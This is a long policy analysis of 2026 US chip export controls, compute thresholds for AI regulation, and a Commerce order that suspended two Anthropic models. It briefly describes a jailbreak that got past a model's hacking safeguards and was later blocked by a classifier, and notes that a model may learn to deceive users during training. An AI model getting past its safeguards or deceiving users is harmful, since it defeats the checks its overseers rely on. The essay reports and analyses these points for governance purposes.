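*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule on renting, took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send restricted chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or anywhere else under a US arms embargo. The rule also applies if the company's ultimate parent is in one of those places. BIS reviews applications case by case.

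The threshold for a significant volume is 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Dividing the threshold by the TPP of one chip gives the equivalent number of chips. The table uses the speeds in SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*.

| Chip | TPP | Chips at the threshold | Full eight-chip servers that fit below it |
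|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | About 758 | 94 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 41 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 222 | 27 |

The B300's score is higher only because it is faster at 4-bit operations (13,500 trillion a second × 4 bits = 54,000). At 8 or 16 bits, it is no faster than the B200. A customer who trains models at 8 or 16 bits would therefore get 50% more computing power from the permitted number of B200s than from the permitted number of B300s.

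The threshold of 758 H100s is a small cluster by industry standards. The Osaka deal, at 15,000 B200s, would be 45 times the threshold. But a cluster of the permitted size is still useful. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 2.8 million H800 chip-hours over less than two months. On 758 H800s, it would have taken about five months. So the threshold would slow down a company training a model of late-2024 quality abroad, and would be a much greater obstacle to training the largest models of 2026.

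A company could try to stay below the threshold by renting from several sites. The rule therefore adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", meaning sites connected so that they pool their resources, spread work among themselves and copy data to one another as a single system. Suppose an operator provides a Chinese customer with 400 H100s in Singapore and 400 in Malaysia. Each site supplies 6.3 million TPP, for a total of 12.7 million. The operator is over the threshold only if the two sites work as one system.

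The rule also applies after the original sale. If a Malaysian data centre buys 1,000 B300s to serve local banks and two years later leases them all to a Chinese company, the chips' seller has done nothing wrong, but the data centre needs a licence. A later owner of the chips would also need one for such a lease. Data centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions".

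"Knowledge" again includes awareness of a high probability. Unlike an ordinary exporter who sees no red flags, suppliers and data centres must also carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including their direct and indirect ownership. Morrison Foerster adds that the usual exemption for foreign products with little American content does not apply when someone in the supply chain knows of a forbidden use.

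BIS calls this an end-use control, but it depends on who the customer is and how much computing power it gets, and hardly on what the customer computes. The main exception is for "commercial recommender systems", which choose what people see in online shops and on social media. This exception does depend on the actual use, which is hard to verify because a customer can train a language model on the same chips. A data centre would have to inspect the customer's work or trust the customer's description of it.

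### Five more countries

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the required reports are filed. These reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The commerce secretary can add countries to the list, and the government threatens import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

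This part is easier to enforce than the test for renting, because an officer can see the destination in the shipping papers. It also forces a buyer like Megaspeed to explain itself to the government before it gets any chips. Its weakness is that chip smugglers can set up in a sixth country until the United States adds it, much as Iraq's buyers moved to countries without licensing in the 1980s.

The same document tightens the presumption applied to foundries that make chips for designers from restricted countries. It also withdraws the Biden administration's unenforced AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

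### Remaining gaps

The gap that McGuire identified, the sale of chips to Chinese-owned firms inside the United States, seems to remain open. The new control covers exports, re-exports and transfers abroad, so it also appears to leave out a Chinese company that rents chips in an American data centre. Wiley's lawyers note that the rule narrows the old position on remote access without overturning it. Renting is still not an export in itself, but supplying chips for that purpose needs a licence.

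The exemption for American companies in the five added countries is another possible gap. Hao Global was also an American company, with headquarters in Texas, and its paperwork was dishonest. Investigators can check the required reports against the facts, but only if they have time.

Separate sites are a problem even if everyone obeys the rule. Splitting the training of a large model among unconnected data centres is impractical, but each site can run its own copy of the finished model to answer users' questions. So a Chinese company could train at home and rent many small sites abroad to serve customers. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to do roughly this, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

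Industry lawyers at Morrison Foerster, by contrast, think some of the rule's statements about whether earlier rental deals were legal are open to challenge. They advise companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. The comment period closes in January 2027, so the details may still change.

### The first weeks

The rule affected the market quickly. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) cites figures from Liquid Compute, a start-up building an exchange for computing capacity. The hourly price of renting a B300 had risen steadily over the previous year, from $4.55 to $7.72 at the end of October, but fell to $7.19 by 24 November. The company's chief executive said that Asian data centres were trying to sell capacity meant for Chinese customers to American ones. Malaysia told 117 approved data centre projects to comply.

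AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis had tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, and that Nvidia had told partners to halt server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. Some of that business may still go ahead once licences are granted.

Inside China, prices moved in the opposite direction. A smuggled B300 server cost up to $3.4 million in Shenzhen in late November, or about $425,000 for each of its eight chips. Renting one chip at $7.19 an hour costs about $63,000 a year, so a smuggled chip at that price cost as much as nearly seven years of renting. Few companies would pay that if they could easily rent abroad. The high price therefore suggests that the controls are working, but it also increases smugglers' reward for each server they get through.

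### Who checks

BIS has to enforce all this, although the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the new rule, according to the BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the Bureau's resources as "extremely constrained", and CNAS researchers have noted that a single export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Congress gave the agency about $235 million for fiscal 2026, nearly a quarter more than the year before, but its work has also grown, because it must now find out who is using the machines over a network as well as whether shipments arrived.

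AI chips are hard to track because most are made outside the United States, and a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had hidden tracking devices in some shipments, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Such devices can expose a particular smuggling ring, but they are impractical for monitoring hundreds of thousands of chips.

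### What a chip could report

Several researchers want to use the chips themselves to help enforce the rules. Tavenner reports that CSET's team compared five ways to check a chip's location: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Only physical inspections and one type of geolocation, based on timing signals, met all four of the team's criteria, which were that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

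The timing method works because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server in Singapore sends a coded message to a chip, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. In optical fibre, a signal covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. The nearest part of China is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need about 20 milliseconds to answer by fibre. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer without extracting the key or otherwise tampering with the chip.

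CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios and found none in which physical inspections detected more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks. It still recommends inspections as a follow-up. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy considers a software-only version of the timing checks feasible and fairly cheap. Nvidia says it has deployed its own software, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect smuggling.

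A chip that doesn't reply to a location check may be in Shenzhen, or its owner may have disconnected it for an ordinary reason, so a missing reply alone doesn't prove smuggling. Feldgoise expects location checks to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but says nobody can know exactly how much smuggling they would deter.

A chip's location is almost no help in determining who is renting it or for what purpose. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The chip would pass the timing check in both cases.

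Other mechanisms could reveal more about the work chips do. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of a model's weights during training, which inspectors could later compare with the developer's account of the training run. This might show that a developer who claimed to be running a recommender system had trained a large model. It would not show who had paid for the work through a chain of companies, or whether the finished model would be used for customer service or military purposes.

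### Bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require security mechanisms on restricted chips before export. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, these could include periodic location checks, and exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The bill was still a proposal at the end of October 2026. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would put controls on remote access into law.

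McGuire wrote on 5 December that Congress was likely to pass three export control measures by the end of the year. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would keep the restrictions on selling Blackwell chips to China in place for at least 18 months. Another, the MATCH Act, would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and ban exports to China of an important class of machines made by the Dutch company ASML.

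## AI models since 2023: the dispute over regulating by computing power, by use or by company

Limits on chips affect who can get the machines that train AI models. Governments have also begun to regulate the models themselves, and people disagree about what the rules should cover. Some want to regulate how people use AI. Others want extra rules for the most capable models, which in practice has meant models trained with more than a set amount of computation. A third proposal is to regulate the few companies that build these models.

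President Biden set the first such threshold in October 2023, when his Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's legislature used the same number in SB 1047, which would have required developers to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent disasters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A later California law, SB 53, kept the 10^26 threshold. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25.

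### The case for regulating uses

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, opposed SB 1047. He argued that the creator of a model cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it, any more than the maker of a web browser can. He said that if the law held creators responsible for misuse, only big companies with large legal teams could afford to release general-purpose tools. He wanted rules for risky applications, such as those in health care and criminal justice. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared models to electric motors, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb.

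The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz takes the same position. Perault (2025) wrote in the firm's *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that the law punishes someone who attacks a person with a hammer but has no special rules for making hammers. He argues that existing laws on fraud, civil rights and consumer protection already cover most harm done with AI, and that prosecutors mainly need the training and money to enforce them. The firm has a stake in the outcome because it invests in AI start-ups, which would bear some of the cost of rules on development. Even so, such rules would burden start-ups more, since a legal department costs a small company proportionally more than a large one.

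The hammer comparison works less well for dangers that arise before anyone uses the product. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that a model may learn during training to deceive people. Its users can rarely detect this, and they may be the ones it deceives. A rule on use would therefore bind people who can do little about the problem.

Rules on use can also cover far more people than rules on development. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI systems that affect decisions about jobs, loans and other services. The bill defined these decisions so broadly that a business might have needed an assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

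### Does policing use mean watching everyone?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, makes a stronger version of this objection. He argues that regulating use requires the government to check what everyone does with everything, which naturally leads to universal surveillance, while regulating the technology lets the manufacturer deal with the rules and leaves everyone else free.

In May 2024, Dean Ball replied in *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, an article in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that the objection confuses rules on the use of AI with rules on conduct. Rules on use specify what people may do with AI in settings such as classrooms, police departments and insurance companies. For example, the AI Act forbids most uses of AI to infer people's emotions at work or school, although a manager may lawfully read an employee's face, and Ball would regulate neither practice.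 Rules on conduct forbid acts such as fraud or theft whatever tool is used, so officials don't need to monitor AI use in general.

In a reply under the article, a commenter who appears to be the policy analyst Samuel Hammond agreed that Ball's approach was better than Europe's, but noted that rules on conduct still cover far more people than a threshold that applies to only a few laboratories. Ball had written that the reporting requirements in Biden's order were "basically fine".

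Ball's distinction addresses most of the concern about surveillance. It is less helpful for prevention, because police usually investigate after a crime or when they already have a suspect. That may be good enough for fraud, where convictions can deter future offenders and courts can order repayment, but it is much less satisfactory for a man-made epidemic. Criminal law can also punish preparation, but police still need a reason to investigate, as they did with Aum Shinrikyo.

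### One developer instead of millions of users

People who want to regulate the most capable models argue that the developer is the easiest party to watch. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, counted fewer than 20 organisations that had trained a model with more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2024, when Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, listed over a million.

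A developer can also calculate how much computation a model will take before training starts, because it has to reserve the chips. No one can list a general-purpose model's future uses that early. Under the AI Act, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Early notice lets regulators ask for tests before thieves, customers or the developer's own staff can use the model to do harm.

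This case assumes that the amount of computation used to train a model indicates how dangerous it is. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, but Ball and Ramakrishnan note that no research shows that models become likely to cause a catastrophe at 10^26 operations. Most supporters of SB 1047 defended the number as a rough way to identify the next generation of leading models. The old limits on computers did not mark a point at which a machine became useful to weapons designers either.

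### What the thresholds cover

European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The total is cumulative and, according to Pistillo and Villalobos, includes fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and the computation used to generate artificial training data.

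SB 53 also counts the computing power used for fine-tuning and other later training. Its main duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The state attorney general enforces the law, while the European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on these models.

The estimate for Tencent's Hunyuan-Large used a simple formula that outsiders can apply to other models:

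Operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights. During training, each token requires about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameter. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

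The model is therefore at almost four times the European threshold and well under the Californian one. Meta's reported hardware use, about 31 million hours of H100 time, gives a similar estimate of about 4.4 × 10^25 operations if the chips ran at 40 percent of their rated speed. The two estimates differ by about 16 percent, which doesn't matter here but could if a model were close to a threshold.

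Even the developer may not know which computation to count as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a run that crashes and restarts from a saved copy counts twice, and whether a failed experiment counts at all. If a model keeps learning after its release, some of the computation for serving customers may also count as training.

### How a capable model can fall below the threshold

The simplest way to stay below a computing threshold is to train more efficiently. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, five months after Llama 3.1. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about a third of the European threshold and less than a tenth of Llama's total, yet in DeepSeek's own tests the base version of V3 did better than Llama's on most benchmarks. US restrictions on its access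 to chips gave DeepSeek a good reason to save computation, regardless of European law.

Pistillo and Villalobos examined several other methods:

| Method | What the developer does | Estimated saving in training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Trains a new model on a stronger model's outputs | Up to about 10 times |
| Model expansion | Adds untrained parts to a trained model, then trains the larger one | 20 to 76 percent |
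| More computation at run time | Lets the model work longer on each answer, or try many answers | About 100 times, if each answer uses 100 to 1,000 times more computation than usual |

Distillation could let a developer train a large model, keep it private and sell a smaller one that falls below the threshold. The large model would still be over the threshold, but regulators might never hear of it unless they check what companies run internally. The AI Act would partly address this because it counts the computation used to generate training data.

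A developer could also split training into stages that each stay below the threshold. If it trains a model with 6 × 10^24 operations and later adds another 6 × 10^24, neither stage reaches 10^25, but the total is 1.2 × 10^25. The European rule counts the total. Biden's order left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted, which was the main reason Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training.

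This figure is based on research on how a model's prediction error falls as training grows. Using 14.4 percent more computation is calculated to reduce the error by 2 percent, just enough to distinguish from chance. A rule that counted every small change would be impractical, since Hugging Face already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 are more lenient toward companies that modify someone else's model. If the model is already over the threshold, such a company generally takes on the developer's duties only when its modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. For Llama 3.1, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which is more than the threshold.

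The estimates in the table are rough. Pistillo and Villalobos say that most come from experiments not designed to measure savings. Much of the evidence on expansion comes from models that are tiny by current standards. For distillation, one of their charts shows a saving of 60 percent, or a factor of 2.5, far below their upper estimate of a factor of ten.

The clearest real example relies on run-time computation. In September 2024, eleven months after Biden's order, OpenAI released early versions of o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. The smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly used less than 10^26 operations in training. However, the developer pays for the extra computation with every answer, which matters a great deal to a company with millions of customers but much less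 to an attacker who needs one good answer.

### Anthropic's figures

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that these gaps also affect frontier models, not just smaller or cheaper ones. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used under 10^26 operations. He wrote that outside estimates had typically been too high, and he attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms.

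The forum user backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic had confirmed the total includes training after the initial stage. The user called the news bad for proposed international agreements to monitor large computing clusters, because a dangerous model might soon need only a cluster too small to monitor.

In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov lowered his earlier guess that the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations. He now thought they might have about 450 billion active parameters and 60 training tokens for each, or 27 trillion tokens in all. The formula then gives 7.3 × 10^25 operations, about seven times the European threshold but below California's. These are guesses, since Anthropic has not published the numbers. Nesov also pointed out that Kaplan's statement does not rule out that the company's largest models used more than 10^26.

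SB 53 covers Anthropic as a company because one model above the law's threshold of 10^26 operations is enough. But the law requires a report on a new model only if that model is above the threshold. By Kaplan's account, most of the year's Claude models fell below it and would not have needed a report. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, so the gap has mattered little so far. It would matter more with a company that disclosed only what the law required.

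### Regulating the companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these problems by regulating developers as companies. Their sample law covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI. The law could then apply to all of a company's risky activities, whether or not a particular model crosses a threshold.

Some supporters of regulating by company compare AI developers to banks. A drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. But a safe financial product can become risky overnight if the bank that runs it fails, so regulators supervise the bank. An AI company also keeps changing its models after release, and some of its risks don't come from any particular model. For instance, a spy might steal an important algorithm, or an employee might sabotage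 the safety tests.

Regulating by company also removes the need to decide when an altered model counts as a new one. A developer could report at regular intervals any dangerous abilities it had found in its systems, and report major changes in between.

A developer could get round such a rule by dividing its spending among several firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat related firms as one, and that there are so few leading developers that a sham would be obvious. They are probably right about well-known American companies. Related firms can be harder to identify elsewhere, as the unsettled question of who was behind Megaspeed suggests.

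A more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend much less. At $2 an hour for each chip, the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek used to train V3 would cost about $5.6 million. That excludes research, salaries and failed attempts, but it is a small fraction of $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer for risky models from companies behind the frontier. They still think the leading companies would need special rules, because new dangers are likely to appear first in those companies' models.

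Spending thresholds also go out of date. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These totals include serving customers, so they overstate research spending. Still, a $1 billion threshold that would have covered only a few very large companies in 2023 will cover more each year if others grow in the same way. Legislators can at least see this growth in company accounts, without having to follow changes in training methods.

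### Proposals for fixing the thresholds

Legislators have already combined the approaches. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced that SB 53 would become a transparency law for the largest AI companies. The law's revenue test protects start-ups, but a well-funded laboratory that has not yet sold anything would escape the main duties. A test based on spending would cover it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists which companies to cover as one of the main choices California still faces in putting the law into practice. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

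Lowering the threshold would catch more efficient models, along with many that nobody is worried about. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest lowering it only for particular training methods, for example to 10^24 in Europe for distilled models. Regulators would then have to find out how a company had trained its model. They also propose a simpler alternative, covering any model distilled from one above the threshold.

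In October 2026 a federal bill drafted by Anthropic set a threshold of 10^25 operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported an objection from David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, that the bill would eventually cover far smaller start-ups. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported that he put leading models at around 10^27 operations, 100 times the proposed threshold. Kaplan's figures, published four days after those remarks, suggest that the difference is less than tenfold for most Claude models. The cost of computing gives Sacks's objection stronger support. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, so 10^25 would cost roughly $10 million, which many start-ups can raise.

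The AI Act also lets the Commission change the 10^25 threshold, or designate a model below it as posing a systemic risk if its capabilities or reach are comparable to those of models above it. These powers could deal with a model like V3, but only after officials had noticed it and gathered enough evidence to defend their decision. A developer whose model is over the threshold can argue that it does not pose a systemic risk.

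Tests of capability would measure danger more directly than computing power does. A law could apply to any model that gives substantial help with a biological weapon, however little computation went into it. But if a bad result brings legal duties, developers have a reason not to test for dangerous capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this especially harmful because the public depends on developers for much of what it knows about the risks. Requiring every large developer to run the tests would reduce the problem, but lawmakers would again have to decide which companies count as large.

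Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories pause at agreed levels of pretraining loss and other measures until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the initial stage of training, so it falls both when algorithms improve and when computation grows. Kaplan supports shared measures, but warns that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. A limit on pretraining loss would therefore miss some of the progress that made o1-mini so capable.

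## AI models in 2025 and 2026: limits on who may have them, and how copies spread

The thresholds in European and Californian law decide which developers have extra duties. The United States has also tried to control who may have a finished model. In January 2025 it issued a rule restricting exports of model weights, but never enforced it. In June 2026 it restricted who could use two of Anthropic's models over the internet, and Anthropic complied within hours by switching them off for everyone. Neither restriction covered the models that anyone can download for free, the best of which are Chinese.

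### The control on weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, added classification 4E091 to the US control list. It covered the weights of closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, if they were trained with at least 10^26 operations. Exporting these weights required a licence, but according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could use an exception for any destination not under an arms embargo. The Bureau set security conditions for storing the weights abroad. It considered weights riskier than chips because a thief could copy them and send them anywhere instantly.

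The rule put no new limits on using a model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model.

The control also exempted open-weight models, and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, even if it had been trained with more than 10^26 operations. There was little point in controlling a model when people could download a better one. The second exemption meant that the control would cover less as open models improved, and that a Chinese company could exempt an American model by releasing a stronger open-weight one.

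Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. The classification stayed in the regulations until the Bureau removed it in November 2026, in the same rule that restricted chip rental. Nobody had to obey it, so there is no evidence of how people would have got round it. By Kaplan's account, most of the Claude models of 2026 fell below the control's threshold, so it would not have covered them.

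### The order of 12 June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and blocked most requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners who used it to defend computer systems.

Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the department set a 90-minute deadline. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for all customers and announced this that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access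 to Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed available.

This was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for particular transactions. Such letters take effect at once, without a published rule or a comment period. Commerce had often used them to stop chip sales to specific Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world and a product that had faced no export restrictions before.

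The letter did not explain the government's concern in any detail. Officials had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks's claim that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Another explanation is that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities, though Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* notes that this account has only one source.

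Anthropic later tested other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker ones could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a vulnerability, and every other model tested could do the same, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, and outsiders could use most of them to check the claim.

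### How access came back

On 26 June Commerce exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the approved users were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable, although it had stronger safeguards than Mythos. Restoring Mythos first makes sense for a restriction based on users, because it had a short list of known customers, while Fable was open to the public. On the same day another developer, at the government's request, limited its new models to a small group of partners whose names it had given to officials.

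The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects harmful requests, and said it blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary programming, and the system then hands those requests to an older model. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to new models, tell it quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had cited "significant progress" in his letter of 26 June, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

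The technical fix was narrow, which fits Anthropic's description of the problem better than Sacks's. But the government also obtained commitments that Anthropic might not have offered so readily if its best model had been running.

### Is using a model an export?

Commerce's power to issue this order is doubtful. A "deemed export" to a foreigner inside the United States requires a "release" of technology or source code, but someone who uses Fable gets an answer without receiving the weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a release is a stretch, because the Bureau of Industry and Security explained in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology is not a release. The Bureau's earlier opinions on remote computing support the same conclusion.

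The government could answer that access to a model amounts to release, because a customer who asks enough questions can copy the model's abilities. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. With effort, an engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet the rules on releases inside the country exempt object code.

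Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that some of a model's answers, such as working code for a cyberattack, might qualify as technology, which the regulations define as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. That would justify a control on those answers, but the order covered every use of both models, including recipes and homework help.

The department also relied on a provision about military intelligence services in listed countries, including China and Russia, and used it to restrict users in Canada. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the order a week later.

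### What one supplier can switch off

The order was enforced faster than any restriction governments had tried on chemicals, encryption or drones. Anthropic controlled every authorised copy of the weights, so one letter ended access worldwide, including through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, with no need to search containers or visit buyers.

The order was very hard to apply only to the users it forbade, because many people use a model without logging in to it, through an office program or a coding tool that sends requests in the background. To obey the order exactly, Anthropic would have needed to know each user's nationality, so in practice a restriction on some users became a ban on the technology. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to trace every such background connection and to find out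 which of their own employees were foreign nationals.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task, usually with no right to compensation. The immediate damage was probably modest, because they could switch to an older Claude model and Fable had been out for only three days. Security teams lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems, and critics quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders".

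The order also affected Anthropic's own staff, though it did not cover immigrants who had become citizens or permanent residents. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) therefore overstates the effect when it says that a ban on foreign nationals locks out most of the engineers. It bases this claim on the fact that up to 70 percent of technical staff at leading American laboratories were born abroad.

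In the longer term, the restrictions damage trust. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that overly strict controls drive buyers to foreign alternatives, citing encryption and high-performance computers among the precedents. He also thinks loose controls let technology leak to China and Russia, and he sees no good way out. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) blames the fact that no standard process or milder remedy exists for handling a problem like the one Amazon found.

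### Weights for anyone

On 13 June, the day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model under a licence that lets anyone run and change it. Graylin and Rosenwasser call this a response to the order. Z.ai must have trained the model well before the order, which at most gave the company a better time to release it and a selling point.

Publishing a model's weights spreads the model more completely than any other method, and it lets users train away the safeguards. American law has little power over a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, and export control 4E091 would have exempted American companies that did the same.

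Many developers have switched to such models. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models went from under 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. These figures exaggerate the shift, because OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, while large companies often buy closed models from their makers or from cloud providers.

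The US government could still restrict domestic use of foreign open-weight models. In July 2026, after reports that it was considering this, a group representing 179 founders and technology companies asked for safeguards tied to capabilities, users and deployment rather than to publication. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued in a joint statement that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in the same week, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Both sell closed models that compete with the free ones. The Chinese government could also stop its companies from releasing weights, but it could not withdraw those already published.

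### How far behind the open models are

In July 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and scheduled the release of its weights for the same month. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart compared its hacking ability with that of the leading closed models, and Woodward and Rogoyski give the results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
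| Attacks on a browser component that ended in running the attacker's own code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through a simulated company network | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete break-ins on that network | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 or 7 in 10 attempts |

The second test allows a rough estimate of the delay. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that the best public models of early 2026 had completed just over half of a realistic simulated attack on a company, but none had finished it. In July, Kimi K3 completed just over half on average and finished once. If the two simulations were comparable, the best open-weight model was about four to six months behind the best public closed ones. It was further behind at writing difficult exploits, where it never achieved the most serious result.

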